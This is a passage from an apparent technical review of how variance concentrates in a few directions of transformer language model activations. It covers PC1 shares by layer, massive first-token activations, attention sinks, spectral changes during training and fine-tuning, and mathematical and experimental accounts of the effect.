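| Where they measured | PC1 share, trained | PC1 share, untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 5.0% | 4.5–4.9% |
| Layer 1 | 21.0% | 4.2–4.9% |
| Layer 2 | 59.4% | 3.9–5.0% |
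| Layer 4 | 93.3% | 3.8–4.6% |
| Layer 7 | 90.8% | 4.1–4.4% |
| Layer 9 | 78.1% | 4.1–4.6% |
| Layer 10 | 45.4% | 4.0–4.5% |
| Layer 11 | 64.0% | 4.1–4.4% |
| After final normalisation | 6.0% | 3.9–4.1% |

The dominant direction appears within the first four layers, persists through the middle of the network and weakens towards the end, then partly recovers in the last layer. Final normalisation removes most of it. In Pythia-1.4B, the PC1 share had already fallen before normalisation, from 94% at layer 3 and 93% at layer 12 to 11% at layer 23, the last layer.

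In the untrained copies, a single direction holds 4–5% of the variance, more than thirty times the 0.13% it would hold if the variance were equal in all 768 directions. Token frequency probably explains this. An untrained embedding gives each token a random vector, and random vectors in 768 dimensions are nearly perpendicular. A token that makes up a fraction $p$ of the text therefore puts roughly a fraction $p$ of the variance along its own vector, and the most common token in English text makes up about 5% of it. If this is right, the high-variance directions already separate *the*, *of* and commas from other tokens before training starts. A part-of-speech probe on those directions would have some success from word frequency alone, so studies that locate syntax there need an untrained model as a control.

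The same rise and fall occurs in many other models. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2023), in *The Shape of Learning*, computed centred PC1 shares on Wikipedia text, in batches of at least 4,096 vectors. They compared decoders, which use only earlier tokens to predict the next one, with encoders such as BERT, which use the text on both sides of a token. All the decoders they examined, including GPT-2, OPT, Llama 2 and Falcon, had a bell-shaped profile that peaked in the middle layers, while the encoders had a flatter profile.

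Razzhigaev and colleagues present this as a contrast between encoders and decoders, but the two groups also normalise in different places. The three encoders they name, BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, normalise the running sum itself, while nearly all the decoders use the Pre-LN design. We therefore cannot tell from this comparison whether the contrast comes from the encoder-decoder difference or from the placement of normalisation.

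Other studies describe this depth profile as a fall in entropy. According to Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues, Skean and colleagues reported in 2025 that the entropy of the spectrum drops sharply in the middle layers and recovers later, and explained the drop as the model discarding information it does not need. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues call the drop a compression valley. They measured it in six models with 410 million to 8 billion parameters on 7,500 grade-school mathematics problems. Entropy fell at the same layers where the start token's vector grew to between 1,000 and 10,000 times its earlier length. Layer-to-layer changes in that length and in entropy had a correlation of about −0.9. In Pythia-410M, both changes occurred at layer 5 regardless of the input.

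This timing counts against the idea that the model is discarding information. A theorem in the same paper shows that a single very large vector is enough to produce the drop, and the other tokens can keep all their differences when this happens. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also find that the middle layers supply the best vectors for tasks such as comparing and classifying texts, which would be surprising if those layers had lost most of their content.

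These results are consistent with Ethayarajh's finding that GPT-2's last layer has the narrowest cone, because the PC1 share and the mean cosine are sensitive to different changes. Making one token's vector a thousand times longer can determine the PC1 share while hardly affecting the mean cosine. An offset shared by all tokens can determine the mean cosine, with little effect on the PC1 share.

### Changes during training

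The dominant direction develops early in training. In Pythia-410M and Pythia-6.9B, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues saw the long start-token vectors and the drop in entropy appear together around step 1,000 of 143,000 and remain until the end. Razzhigaev and colleagues found that the PC1 share in Pythia-2.8B and Bloom-3B, an open multilingual model, grew at first and then levelled off.

They also tracked intrinsic dimension, which they estimated using only close neighbours. For each vector, the method divides the distance to its second-nearest neighbour by the distance to its nearest. If the points lie on a $k$-dimensional surface, this ratio exceeds a value $\mu$ with probability $\mu^{-k}$. It exceeds 2 for a quarter of the points when $k$ is 2, and for about one in a thousand when $k$ is 10. A few enormous vectors barely affect the estimate. Averaged over layers, the estimated dimension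 rose steeply early in training and then declined, in models from 560 million to 7 billion parameters. The PC1 share and the intrinsic dimension can therefore increase together, so they can't both measure how many directions a model uses.

Li and colleagues found a similar rise and decline with a third measure, the exponentiated entropy of the covariance eigenvalues. They computed it from the last tokens of 15,000 web texts at successive checkpoints of Pythia and of OLMo-2, a family of open models from the research institute AI2. The loss fell almost steadily, but the effective rank went through three phases:

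1. In the warmup phase, while the learning rate is still increasing, the vectors collapse onto a few directions. The models produce repetitive text that has little to do with the prompt.
2. In the entropy-seeking phase, the effective rank grows to two or three times its earlier value.
3. In the compression-seeking phase, variance concentrates again along the leading directions and the effective rank falls. OLMo-2 7B went on to show further expansion and contraction late in training.

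To connect these phases with what the models learn, Li and colleagues compared Pythia's predictions with those of a simple program that finds the longest match for the current text in the training data and predicts whatever followed it. Agreement peaked late in the second phase, then stayed level or fell slightly. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, rose mostly in the third phase, while accuracy on multiple-choice science questions improved in both the second and third. Li and colleagues infer that expansion is associated with learning short phrases and compression with learning longer-range dependencies. The evidence is primarily correlational, as they acknowledge. Many things improve over the same stretch of training, so the fall in effective rank may not be the cause of the better trivia scores.

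The collapse in the first phase must have some immediate cause other than the appearance of massive activations, because Li and colleagues measured only last tokens, which leaves out the start token that dominates the other measurements. The two could still have the same origin in early training, and the timing fits, since Pythia's learning rate increases for about the first 1,430 steps. Li and colleagues also found the phases in intermediate layers, but this does not settle the cause, because the finding comes from the same spectral measures.

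After pretraining, developers usually adapt a model in further stages. Li and colleagues followed the three that turned Llama-3.1-8B into Tülu 3.1, an assistant from AI2:

- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on example responses. Effective rank rose steadily.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it to make preferred responses more likely relative to rejected ones. Effective rank rose further.
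- Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems. Effective rank fell.

The fall under RLVR coincided with less varied answers. On problems from a mathematics competition, the model did better after RLVR than before it when given 16 attempts per problem, but worse when given 256. This suggests that RLVR made good solutions more frequent and rare ones even rarer. However, the three stages were run in sequence on a single model family, each with different data, so it is hard to tell how much of each change is due to the training method. RLVR also started from a spectrum that the other two stages had just widened.

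Li and colleagues link expansion under fine-tuning to a loss of robustness. They fine-tuned successive checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B on one set of dialogues. Later checkpoints did better on held-out dialogues from the same set but not on a second set. Here too the amount of pretraining changed along with the spectrum.

### Power-law exponents

*Evolution of the Spectral Dimension of Transformer Activations* (Liu, Paquette and Sous, 2025) reports power-law exponents $\alpha$ below 1 that increased gradually across layers and over fine-tuning. Larger exponents were associated with better generalisation.

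An exponent below 1 is hard to reconcile with a PC1 share of 93% if the power law is supposed to describe the whole spectrum. In 768 dimensions, an exact power law with $\alpha = 1$ gives the first direction about 14% of the variance, and any smaller exponent gives it less. A share of 93% would require an exponent of about 4. The power law can therefore hold only for the directions after the first, or for vectors without massive activations.

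*Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) compares exponents before and after pretraining. The highest values, above 1, occurred in the deep layers of untrained models. Exponents fell during training and were often below 1 afterwards. Liu and colleagues found that exponents rose during fine-tuning, but fine-tuning starts from a trained model, so both results can be right.

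Liu, Paquette and Sous (2026) followed up with larger models in *Spectral Lens*. They trained decoders with 12, 36 and 48 layers and up to 3.57 billion parameters, varying the batch size, which is the amount of text the model processes between weight updates. They tuned the learning rate for each batch size and compared models at equal loss. The activation spectra still differed systematically with batch size, while runs that differed only in their random starting weights had similar spectra. Two models can therefore predict text equally well but distribute their variance differently, which is evidence against treating a spectrum as a direct record of what a model has learned about language.

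The exponent comes from a fit to ranks well below the top, from the 100th to the 200th direction in the 12-layer models and further down in the larger ones. A smaller exponent early in training, meaning a flatter tail, predicted that a run would need less text to reach its target loss. Within each family of 12-layer models, the rank correlation averaged 0.97. This is weaker evidence than it appears, since each family had at most six batch sizes, and the 36-layer families had at most four. Four runs fall into perfect order by chance once in 24 times. In the 36-layer models, the correlation was weak or inconsistent in sign in the early and middle layers, and strong only in the deepest layer measured.

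In 2025 a larger spectral exponent seemed to indicate better generalisation, while in a 2026 study a smaller one seemed to indicate greater efficiency. The later study measures a different outcome and fits only a narrow band of the spectrum early in pretraining, so it does not refute the earlier correlation. Together, the results do not support treating either a steep or a flat spectrum as good in itself.

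### Is anisotropy inherent to transformers?

One popular explanation of the cone is that rare words cause it. The usual training objective lowers the scores of every token that does not come next, so it repeatedly pushes rare tokens in a common direction. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, tested this explanation on models that should be less prone to the problem. Some build their vectors from characters or bytes and so have no rare vocabulary items in their input. Others process speech or images.

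Judged by mean cosine similarity, every character-based model had a marked cone in at least one layer, and those that also predicted characters or bytes seemed to have narrower cones than the rest. In the speech models, which included OpenAI's Whisper, mean cosine similarity was at least 0.2 in every layer. Rare words therefore cannot be the whole explanation for anisotropy. Among the image models, the transformer MiT had no visible cone, and another transformer, ViT, had low mean cosine similarity in every layer. Most convolutional networks, which do not use self-attention, also had no cone, although ResNet-50 did.

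Given these exceptions, the title overstates the evidence. ViT and MiT use self-attention but show little or no cone, and a cone also appears in ResNet-50 and the ELMo model Ethayarajh measured, neither of which has self-attention. Godey and colleagues are more careful in the published abstract, where they write that anisotropy "might actually be inherent" to transformer-based models. They also argue from the behaviour of untrained attention layers, but that argument concerns the causes of anisotropy, not the survey itself.

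Researchers have also tested whether a shared offset explains the cone by checking whether layers with a longer average vector have a higher mean cosine. They found no significant correlation in GPT-2, Whisper-base and some other models. This doesn't show that the cone has another source, because the average vector also gets longer when all the vectors get longer, as they tend to do with depth. Mean cosine ignores length, so this growth can hide the relation.

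In *Anisotropy Is Not Inherent to Transformers*, Machina and Mercer (2024) present the larger Pythia models as counterexamples, because they found these models' embedding spaces to be isotropic. They attribute this to the final layer normalisation, which these models learn to use in a way that evens out the vectors. If they are right, any explanation that predicts a cone at the output of every transformer language model is wrong.

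Much of the disagreement comes from examining different parts of the model. Godey and colleagues count a model as anisotropic if some of its layers are, whereas Machina and Mercer's explanation concerns the last step before the output. Pythia can fit both descriptions. Measurements can vary greatly within one model. In Pythia-1.4B, Delisle and Tan found that the first principal component (PC1) accounts for 93% of the variance in the middle of the network and 11% at the last layer. Because these shares measure only variance, they don't show whether the vectors have a common offset. Pythia's final normalisation can change both the shares and the offset. It equalises the vectors' lengths, which weakens a direction created by a few very long vectors, and it adds a learned constant to each coordinate, which can cancel an offset that all tokens share.

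The word *inherent* can also mean two different things. One is that the architecture produces the unevenness before any learning. For variance, the untrained copies of Pythia-160M are evidence against this, since their PC1 share stayed at 4–5% in every layer. The other is that ordinary training reliably produces the unevenness, and the evidence for this is much better, at least for the middle layers of decoders. Even so, Gemma-2-2B has a PC1 share of 9% in its middle block when run without its start token. A trained transformer can therefore process text without a dominant direction, although Gemma's developers did not train it to work without that token.

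## Mathematical arguments for why variance concentrates

The untrained copies of Pythia-160M had no dominant direction, so something in training must create it. The most secure mathematical result on the subject assumes a trained model whose first token has a far longer vector than the rest, and derives how that vector must affect the spectrum. It does not explain how training creates the dominant direction.

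### One very long vector

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues consider the uncentred table for a single passage, with rows $x_0, x_1, \dots, x_{T-1}$. Let $M = \|x_0\|^2$ be the squared length of the first token's vector, and let $R$ be the sum of the squared lengths of the others. The total squared length is then $M + R$.

For any direction $u$ of length one, the squared length that lies along $u$ is $\sum_i (x_i^\top u)^2$. The largest value this sum can reach is $\sigma_1^2$, the square of the table's largest singular value, so every particular choice of $u$ gives a lower bound on $\sigma_1^2$. The proof chooses the direction of the first token, $v = x_0/\|x_0\|$:

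$$\sigma_1^2 \;\geq\; \sum_i (x_i^\top v)^2 \;=\; M + \sum_{i\geq 1}\|x_i\|^2\cos^2\theta_i \;=\; M + \alpha R$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the angle between $x_i$ and $x_0$, and $\alpha$ is the average of $\cos^2\theta_i$, weighted by squared length. (It has nothing to do with the power-law exponent.) It is 0 if the other vectors are all perpendicular to the first, and 1 if they all lie along the same line. Dividing by the total gives a bound on the top direction's share:

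$$p_1 \;\geq\; \frac{M+\alpha R}{M+R} \;=\; \frac{c+\alpha}{c+1}, \qquad c = \frac{M}{R}$$

Suppose a passage has a first token with length 100 and 99 other tokens with length 1. Then $M$ is 10,000, $R$ is 99, and the share is at least 10,000/10,099 = 0.990, whichever way the short vectors point. If they scatter evenly over 768 dimensions, $\alpha$ is about 1/768, so $\alpha R$ adds only about 0.13 to the numerator.

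A bound on the entropy follows. If the top direction holds a fraction $p$, the entropy is greatest when the remaining $1-p$ is spread evenly over the other $r-1$ directions, where $r$ is the rank of the table:

$$H \;\leq\; -p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p) + (1-p)\ln(r-1)$$

When $p \ge 1/r$, this maximum falls as $p$ rises, so replacing $p$ with the lower bound on the share still gives an upper bound on the entropy. In the example, with $r = 100$, the entropy is at most 0.10 and the effective rank is at most 1.11, compared with 100 if the variance were spread evenly.

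The proof assumes nothing about transformers or language, and only the ratio $c$ matters. In most models, $c$ rises because the first token's vector grows longer. In Gemma 7B, the first vector is already long and the others shrink instead. In Pythia-410M, the bounds are loose in the early layers and nearly exact in the middle layers, even without the $\alpha$ term.

### Centring and pooling

Because the table is uncentred, the share in the theorem can reflect a common offset as well as unequal variance, but the same projection also gives a centred version. Let $y$ be the mean of the other $T-1$ vectors, $D$ the distance from $x_0$ to $y$, and $W$ the sum of squared distances from the other vectors to $y$. After centring, the total squared length is $(1-1/T)D^2 + W$, and at least the first of these two terms lies along the line from $y$ to $x_0$. Therefore

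$$\text{PC1 share} \;\geq\; \frac{(1-1/T)\,D^2}{(1-1/T)\,D^2 + W}$$

If the 99 short vectors in the example average to zero, $D$ is 100, $W$ is 99 and the bound is 9,900/9,999, still 0.990. Adding the same offset to all 100 tokens changes neither $D$ nor $W$. The result for a massive activation therefore also holds for variance, where the bound depends on the first vector's distance from the others rather than from the origin.

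Most published spectra pool many passages, so the top direction's share depends on whether the passages' long vectors point the same way. If every passage has the same long vector, pooling a thousand passages multiplies both $M$ and $R$ by a thousand and leaves the share at 0.990. But if 50 passages had long vectors all perpendicular to one another, each of the 50 directions would hold just under 2% of the total.

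In a decoder with a fixed start token, the long vectors have to be identical. The first position can attend only to itself, so at each layer its vector is the same in every passage. Without a start token, the long vectors can differ. Delisle and Tan ran Llama-3.1-8B without one and still found a PC1 share of 98%, so its long vectors must point in nearly the same direction even when they belong to different words.

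Several long vectors in one passage also weaken the bound. With two perpendicular vectors of length 100, the second counts towards $R$, and the guaranteed share drops to 0.498. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues note that $n$ massive tokens would still keep the effective rank at roughly $n$ or less.

The theorem therefore explains unequal variance and predicts one dominant direction for each distinct direction in which long vectors point. It doesn't constrain the rest of the spectrum, which could be flat or steep. In Llama 3 8B, the dominance disappears when experimenters keep the first token's vector short, but the theorem doesn't explain why models learn to lengthen that vector.

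### Rare words and the softmax

The rare-word explanation of the cone does start from training. It concerns the unembedding vectors, one for each vocabulary item. Write $\gamma_i$ for the vector of item $i$, $h$ for the normalised final vector, and $p_i$ for the probability the model gives to item $i$. One step of plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes the vectors by

$$\Delta\gamma_i = \eta\,(\delta_i - p_i)\,h$$

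where $\delta_i$ is 1 for the token that actually came next and 0 for every other item. The correct item moves towards $h$, and all the others move away from it, in proportion to the probability the model gave them.

Gao, He and colleagues (2019), in *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models*, observed that a rare word is almost never the correct next word during training. Even a word as common as *is* makes up only about 1% of the words in their English–German translation data. Nearly every update therefore pushes a rare word's embedding away from the current final vector. If the final vectors share a component, the embeddings of rare words will all drift in roughly the same direction.

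Their first theorems cover the extreme case of a word that never appears, with all other parameters fixed. The loss then depends on that word's vector $\gamma$ only through the sum of $\ln(\exp(h_i^\top\gamma) + C_i)$ over the final vectors $h_i$, where each $C_i$ is a positive constant. If some direction has a negative dot product with every $h_i$, moving $\gamma$ further in that direction always lowers the loss, so no finite $\gamma$ minimizes it.

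A direction that has a negative dot product with every final vector exists exactly when the origin lies outside the convex hull of the final vectors, the smallest convex region that contains them all. For the final vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), the direction (−1, 0) works, since both dot products are −1. Adding a third final vector at (−1, 0) puts the origin inside the hull, so no direction works.

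The condition is itself a mild kind of cone, because it requires all the final vectors to lie on one side of a plane through the origin. Gao and colleagues argue that layer normalisation nearly guarantees this. Layer normalisation subtracts the average of a vector's coordinates, rescales them, then multiplies each by a learned weight and adds a learned constant. Its outputs lie on a plane that misses the origin unless the constants, each divided by the matching weight, sum to exactly zero. The plane can still pass very close to the origin, in which case the common push is weak. RMSNorm neither subtracts the average nor adds constants, so this proof does not cover the many recent models that use it.

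For words that are rare but not absent, Gao and colleagues split the loss in two. Suppose a fraction $\varepsilon$ of sentences contain the word. Assume that the loss on the other sentences curves upwards at a rate of at least $a$ in every direction, and that the loss on the sentences with the word never exceeds $B$ in size or curves downwards faster than $b$. If $\varepsilon$ is below $a/(a+b)$, the squared distance between the word's best vector and the best vector for an absent word is at most

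$$\frac{4\varepsilon B}{a-\varepsilon(a+b)}$$

With $a = b = B = 1$ and a rate of one sentence in a thousand, the distance is at most 0.06. Two rare words are absent from almost the same sentences, so their vectors should end up close together. This result requires $a > 0$, but in the absent-word theorem the loss flattens out as the vector grows. A penalty on long vectors would add the missing curvature, but a weak penalty makes $a$ small and the bound loose.

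Weight tying extends the effect to the residual stream because the unembedding matrix is also the embedding table. Rare words whose unembedding vectors cluster together therefore also have nearly the same input embeddings. Each tied vector is also updated when its word appears in the input, but rare words receive few of these updates. Without tying, the argument applies only to the unembedding vectors.

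Gao and colleagues found the predicted pattern in a translation transformer with tied weights. Almost all pairs of word vectors had positive cosine similarity, and a few singular values dominated the uncentred table of word vectors. Vectors from Word2Vec, an older method that learns word meanings from nearby words, were spread around the origin.

### Why the optimiser matters

The push on rare words can't fully explain the cone. The probabilities sum to 1, so the updates $\eta(\delta_i - p_i)h$ sum to zero over the vocabulary. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025) point out in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* that plain gradient descent therefore never moves the average vocabulary vector.

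If four words have probabilities 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and the first is correct, their output embeddings move by 0.3, −0.1, −0.1 and −0.1 times $\eta h$. The common word's embedding separates from those of the rare words, but the mean of the four doesn't change because the updates sum to zero.

Adam breaks this balance because it divides each update by the square root of a running average of squared gradients. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk found that for a word's vector, this average is roughly proportional to the word's frequency. For the same gradient, Adam therefore moves the vector of a word that is a hundred times rarer about ten times as far. If Adam tripled only the three rare words' steps in the example, the sum would be −0.6 instead of zero, and the average vector would move away from $h$.

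To test this, they made Adam use one average for the whole vocabulary instead of a separate one for each word, and trained GPT-2-style models both ways. In a model with 125 million parameters and 20 billion training tokens, the shared average reduced the length of the mean word vector from 82% of the average vector length to 3%. This is good evidence that the offset comes mainly from the optimiser, at least in models of this type with tied weights.

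With this correction, the degeneration argument explains the common offset. It predicts one dominant direction in the uncentred unembedding spectrum and a much more even spectrum after centring. Consistent with this, Biś and colleagues (2021), as cited by Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, made word vectors almost isotropic by subtracting their mean. The argument cannot account for the PC1 shares above 90% in the middle layers, because Delisle and Tan computed those after centring. The separation of common from rare words could still leave some frequency-related variance after centring.

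### Offsets in untrained attention

Godey and colleagues look for the cone's origin in self-attention itself. An attention layer multiplies each token's vector by two learned matrices, $W_Q$ and $W_K$, to produce a query and a key. The scaled dot product of one token's query with another's key is a score, and a softmax turns each token's scores into its attention weights on the others.

They fed 16 sequences of 512 embeddings to one randomly initialized BERT block, adding the same offset $b$ to every vector. As they lengthened $b$, the attention scores moved away from zero and the attention weights became sharper, with higher maxima and lower minima. The block's outputs had a slightly higher mean cosine similarity than its inputs at every length of $b$.

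A little algebra shows where the sharpening comes from. Leaving out the scaling, the score that token $i$ gives to token $j$ is

$$(W_Q(x_i+b))^\top (W_K(x_j+b)) = q_i^\top k_j + (W_Q b)^\top k_j + \text{terms that do not depend on } j$$

where $q_i = W_Q x_i$ and $k_j = W_K x_j$. The softmax ignores anything that adds the same amount to all of token $i$'s scores, so only the first two terms matter. The second grows with the offset and doesn't depend on $i$. A long offset therefore makes every token favour the same few others, which resembles an attention sink.

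This effect depends on where the model normalises. BERT passes vectors to its attention layers with the offset at full length. A Pre-LN model normalises them first, which shrinks the differences between tokens when the offset is much longer than those differences. A very long offset should therefore make attention flatter in an untrained Pre-LN block.

Normalisation also accounts for another observation by Godey and colleagues. At a certain offset length, the average input and output vectors were about equally long, and about as long as the vectors in trained BERT. They suggest that a trained model's vectors may settle at such a fixed point. But BERT normalises each block's output, so an untrained block always returns vectors of length $\sqrt{768}$, or about 28. The average output can't be longer than that, so the average input must overtake it as the offset grows.

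Godey and colleagues added the offset by hand, so their experiment does not show how training would produce one. They acknowledge that an offset might help a model form sharp attention patterns, or that training might favour sharp patterns that then cause an offset.

In published checkpoints of MultiBERT, a set of repeated training runs of BERT, the average query and the average key in almost every attention head came to point in either the same direction or opposite directions during training. They mostly pointed in the same direction in the first layers and in opposite directions in the last layers. Attention became sharper over the same period.

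However, the alignment does not explain the sharpening. The product of the average query and the average key adds the same amount to every score, which leaves the softmax output unchanged, so sharper attention has to come from differences between keys. In BERT, queries and keys can also drift without any change in the residual stream, because the model adds a learned constant to each. Godey and colleagues describe their results as correlations and note that they haven't proved that sharp attention requires anisotropy.

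Their argument concerns the common offset, which they measure by mean cosine. They predict one shared direction, but not how the variance is distributed after centring. The block raised the mean cosine only a little, so they also haven't shown that untrained attention alone produces much of a cone.

### Frequent tokens and flat directions

Bernas and colleagues try to explain why variance concentrates in a few directions. They treat the vectors for related meanings as lying near a smooth curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the residual stream. Close to any point, the surface looks flat. The directions along it at that point are its tangent directions, and the perpendicular directions, into which it bends, are its normal directions.

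A tight cloud of points looks flat even on a strongly curved surface. On a circle of radius 1, for example, moving 0.1 along the curve takes a point about 0.1 along the tangent line but only 0.005 away from it, and moving 0.01 takes it only 0.00005 away. In general, a displacement of size $t$ along the surface produces a deviation of order $t^2$ from the tangent space, so the variance is of order $t^2$ in tangent directions and $t^4$ in normal ones.

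Bernas and colleagues argue that frequent tokens form such tight clouds, which hide the curvature. For evidence, they tracked each token's row of the embedding table across training checkpoints. In Pythia and SmolLM2, a family of small open models, the rows of more frequent tokens stayed closer to their average positions, with a correlation of about −0.5 between log frequency and distance from the average. In two sizes of EuroBERT, a multilingual encoder, the correlations were −0.2 and 0.1.

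This evidence concerns how much a table entry moves during training, not how much a token's vector varies across contexts. The assumption looks doubtful in the deeper layers, because Ethayarajh found that *the*, *of* and *to* have some of the most context-dependent vectors.

The derivation also includes the claim that sampling would over-represent curved directions if the clouds were wider. This claim doesn't hold in general, because the derivation adds a term for the surface's intrinsic curvature that the standard expansion of volume subtracts. The central point still holds, because every curvature term shrinks with $t^2$ whatever its sign.

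#### How training could amplify them

When a layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, the gradient for the weights is the product of the input and an error signal from the layer's output. A tangent component of the input, of size $t$, therefore contributes a gradient of order at most $t$, and a normal component, of size $t^2$, contributes one of order at most $t^2$. When $t$ is small, training should adjust the weights mainly along tangent directions. The layer then responds more strongly to those directions, which further strengthens the gradients along them. Attention scores multiply two vectors, so their purely tangent terms are of order $t^2$, while terms with a normal component are of order $t^3$ or smaller.

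Both results are upper limits on sizes, so they don't establish the ratio of those sizes. The tangent gradient could be far below its limit if the error signal were unrelated to the tangent component. Bernas and colleagues also restrict the mechanism to small $t$ and early training, and expect later training to reshape the directions.

#### The test on real gradients

They tested the prediction on ten language models, both encoders and decoders, with up to 1.7 billion parameters, using 24 tokens per model, six from each of four frequency bands. At early checkpoints, they collected each token's activations in 24 contexts and used principal component analysis to find the 4 to 12 directions with the most variance, as a stand-in for the tangent directions. They then computed ordinary gradients of the training loss on eight other contexts, at checkpoints from the first and last 30% of training.

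For each token, they compared the gradient's squared size per direction in the tangent set with that in an equally large set of perpendicular directions, and in 20 random perpendicular sets of the same size. In the early phase, this value was usually higher in the tangent set than in the first perpendicular set, often by a factor of ten or more, and in most cases it was also higher than in all 20 random sets.

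The ratio usually shrank later in training. In the middle layer of EuroBERT-610m, it fell from 21 early in training to 2.3 late in training. But in the middle layer of ModernCamemBERT, a French encoder, it rose from 66 to 337, which does not fit the account of an early effect that later fades.

A further test removed each set from the gradients and recomputed IsoScore\*. In the same EuroBERT layer, removing the tangent set early in training raised the score by 24% of its original value, while removing the control set lowered it by 0.2%. In the last layer of Pythia-410M late in training, removing the tangent set lowered the score by 2.8%. The score can fall even when the removed set held most of the variance, because the remaining directions can be even more uneven among themselves. For example, if the eigenvalues are 100, 10, 1 and 0.001, the top two hold 99% of the variance, but removing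 them lowers the score from 0.07 to below 0.01.

The main weakness is that the controls match the tangent set in number of directions but not in variance. The gradient matrix is a sum of error signals multiplied by activations, so directions with large activations produce large gradients almost automatically. If the tangent set has 50 times the variance per direction, the ratio should be about 50 even if the error signals are unrelated to the activations. Shuffling the error signals among tokens would show how much of the ratio remains.

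The test also does not detect curvature. Principal component analysis finds high-variance directions in any stretched cloud of points, including one with no underlying surface. The results therefore support the simpler claim that gradients are largest in the directions where activations already vary most.

A supplementary analysis of the embedding table has a related problem. In Pythia-1B, the row for *to* changed 129 times as much along its tangent directions as along random ones early in training, compared with 2.6 times for the rarer *gains*. Bernas and colleagues derived the tangent directions from each row's own path during training, so the ratios were bound to be high. The difference between frequent and rare words is more informative than the ratios.

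If the mechanism works, it explains why the variance around each token is large in several directions and small in many others. It does not predict a single dominant direction or a smooth power law. Tangent directions can differ between tokens, and the argument does not determine how they combine into the spectrum of the whole stream.

#### The link to syntax

To connect this geometry to syntax, Bernas and colleagues cite work that recovered distances in a sentence's parse tree from a linear transformation of its token vectors, and work that reported separate syntactic and semantic subspaces in BERT. They infer from this that the structure of syntax favours a few linear directions.

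However, their derivation includes frequency and curvature but no syntactic variable. They grouped their test tokens by frequency and did not check whether any tangent direction encodes part of speech, agreement or parse structure. The most frequent English words are mostly grammatical, so directions that training amplifies for frequent tokens could easily carry syntactic information, but they could also carry only frequency. A gradient test cannot distinguish between these two possibilities.

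## Experiments that change the network or its training

If one very long vector creates the dominant direction, as the large-norm theorem implies, keeping that vector short should remove the direction. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tried this on trained models. Other groups have trained new models with different layers, optimisers or loss functions, which can show what makes the vector long.

### Keeping the first token's vector short

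Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues cancelled the MLP's addition to the first token's vector, and to no other, at the layers where its length jumps:

$$x_0^{(l+1)} = x_0^{(l)} + \text{Attn}^{(l)}(x_0^{(l)})$$

In Llama 3 8B, one cancellation in the first layer was enough to keep the length of the first token's vector within a factor of two of the others. Normally it becomes at least a hundred times as long. The entropy of the uncentred spectrum stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02. The attention sinks also disappeared. Normally, 85% to 100% of the heads in a layer give the first token at least 30% of their attention on average, but no heads did after the cancellation.

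How even the spectrum became is unclear because the paper gives these entropies in bits but elsewhere calls the measure normalised, which would make it a fraction of the largest possible entropy. An entropy of 0.5 bits would mean an effective rank of 1.4, with the vectors still almost along one line, while half of the maximum would mean an effective rank of about 12 for a prompt of 150 tokens. The normalised reading is more plausible, since Delisle and Tan measured a PC1 share of only 2.9% in Llama-3.1-8B without the first position.

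In other models, the first token's vector grows in more than one stage, at layers 3 and 4 in Qwen2 7B and at layer 0 and layers 5 to 7 in Pythia-410M. Cancelling one stage weakened the drop in entropy, and cancelling all of them removed it. In Pythia-410M, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also capped the largest values directly. Tighter caps raised entropy and generally weakened the sinks, though the effect on the sinks was less predictable. In some models the sinks remained after the drop in entropy was removed, so the experiment is stronger evidence about the spectrum than about attention.

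### How a massive activation arises

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, found that one or two early layers in Llama and Qwen models write the extreme values into the stream. Later layers add values to the same coordinates, but these are typically a hundred to a thousand times smaller, so the running sum hardly changes. Near the end, one or a few layers cancel the extreme values by writing values of about the same size with the opposite sign. In Qwen3 8B, which has 36 layers, the seventh layer's MLP writes the extreme values and the MLPs of the last two layers cancel them. This is probably why the PC1 share rises early, stays high and falls near the output in many decoders.

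The MLPs in these models can amplify one direction very strongly. They compute two linear functions of their normalised input $h$, pass one through a smooth function called SiLU, and multiply the results. For the tokens in question, SiLU leaves its input almost unchanged, so every output coordinate is a quadratic function of $h$. In Llama 2 7B, a single direction $s$ dominates this function for each coordinate $k$ that becomes massive:

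$$F_k(h) \approx \lambda_k\,(s^\top h)^2 = \lambda_k\, d\cos^2\theta$$

Here $\theta$ is the angle between $h$ and $s$, and the second form holds because normalisation gives $h$ a length of $\sqrt{d}$. With $d = 4{,}096$, a randomly oriented token has an average squared cosine of 1/4,096 and gets an output of about $\lambda_k$. A token with a cosine of 0.5 gets $1{,}024\,\lambda_k$. The massive coordinates share nearly the same $s$, so they become large together in fixed proportions. The long vectors in different texts therefore point in nearly the same direction.

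The first token aligns with $s$ because it can attend only to itself. Attention therefore applies the same linear map to it in every text, and this map turns almost any token towards $s$. Sun and colleagues put each of Llama 3 8B's 128,256 vocabulary items in first position, and 99.8% of them developed massive activations. Across models, the exceptions were mainly rare characters whose embeddings had barely changed from their random starting values. Because almost any token aligns with $s$ when it comes first, Delisle and Tan still found a dominant direction in Llama without its start token. Full stops and line breaks later in a text can align with $s$ in a similar way, since they attend mostly to themselves in the early layers.

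Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, found that normalisation also contributes to the massive activation in Qwen3-4B. At the layer where the activation appears, RMSNorm gives large learned weights to the coordinates in which the first token's vector is concentrated, so that vector enters the MLP longer than the other tokens' vectors. They conclude that the MLP is the main source of the extreme values and that normalisation regulates their size. The single-layer description does not fit every model, since Pythia-410M and Qwen2 7B build up the long vector over several layers.

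### Growth during training

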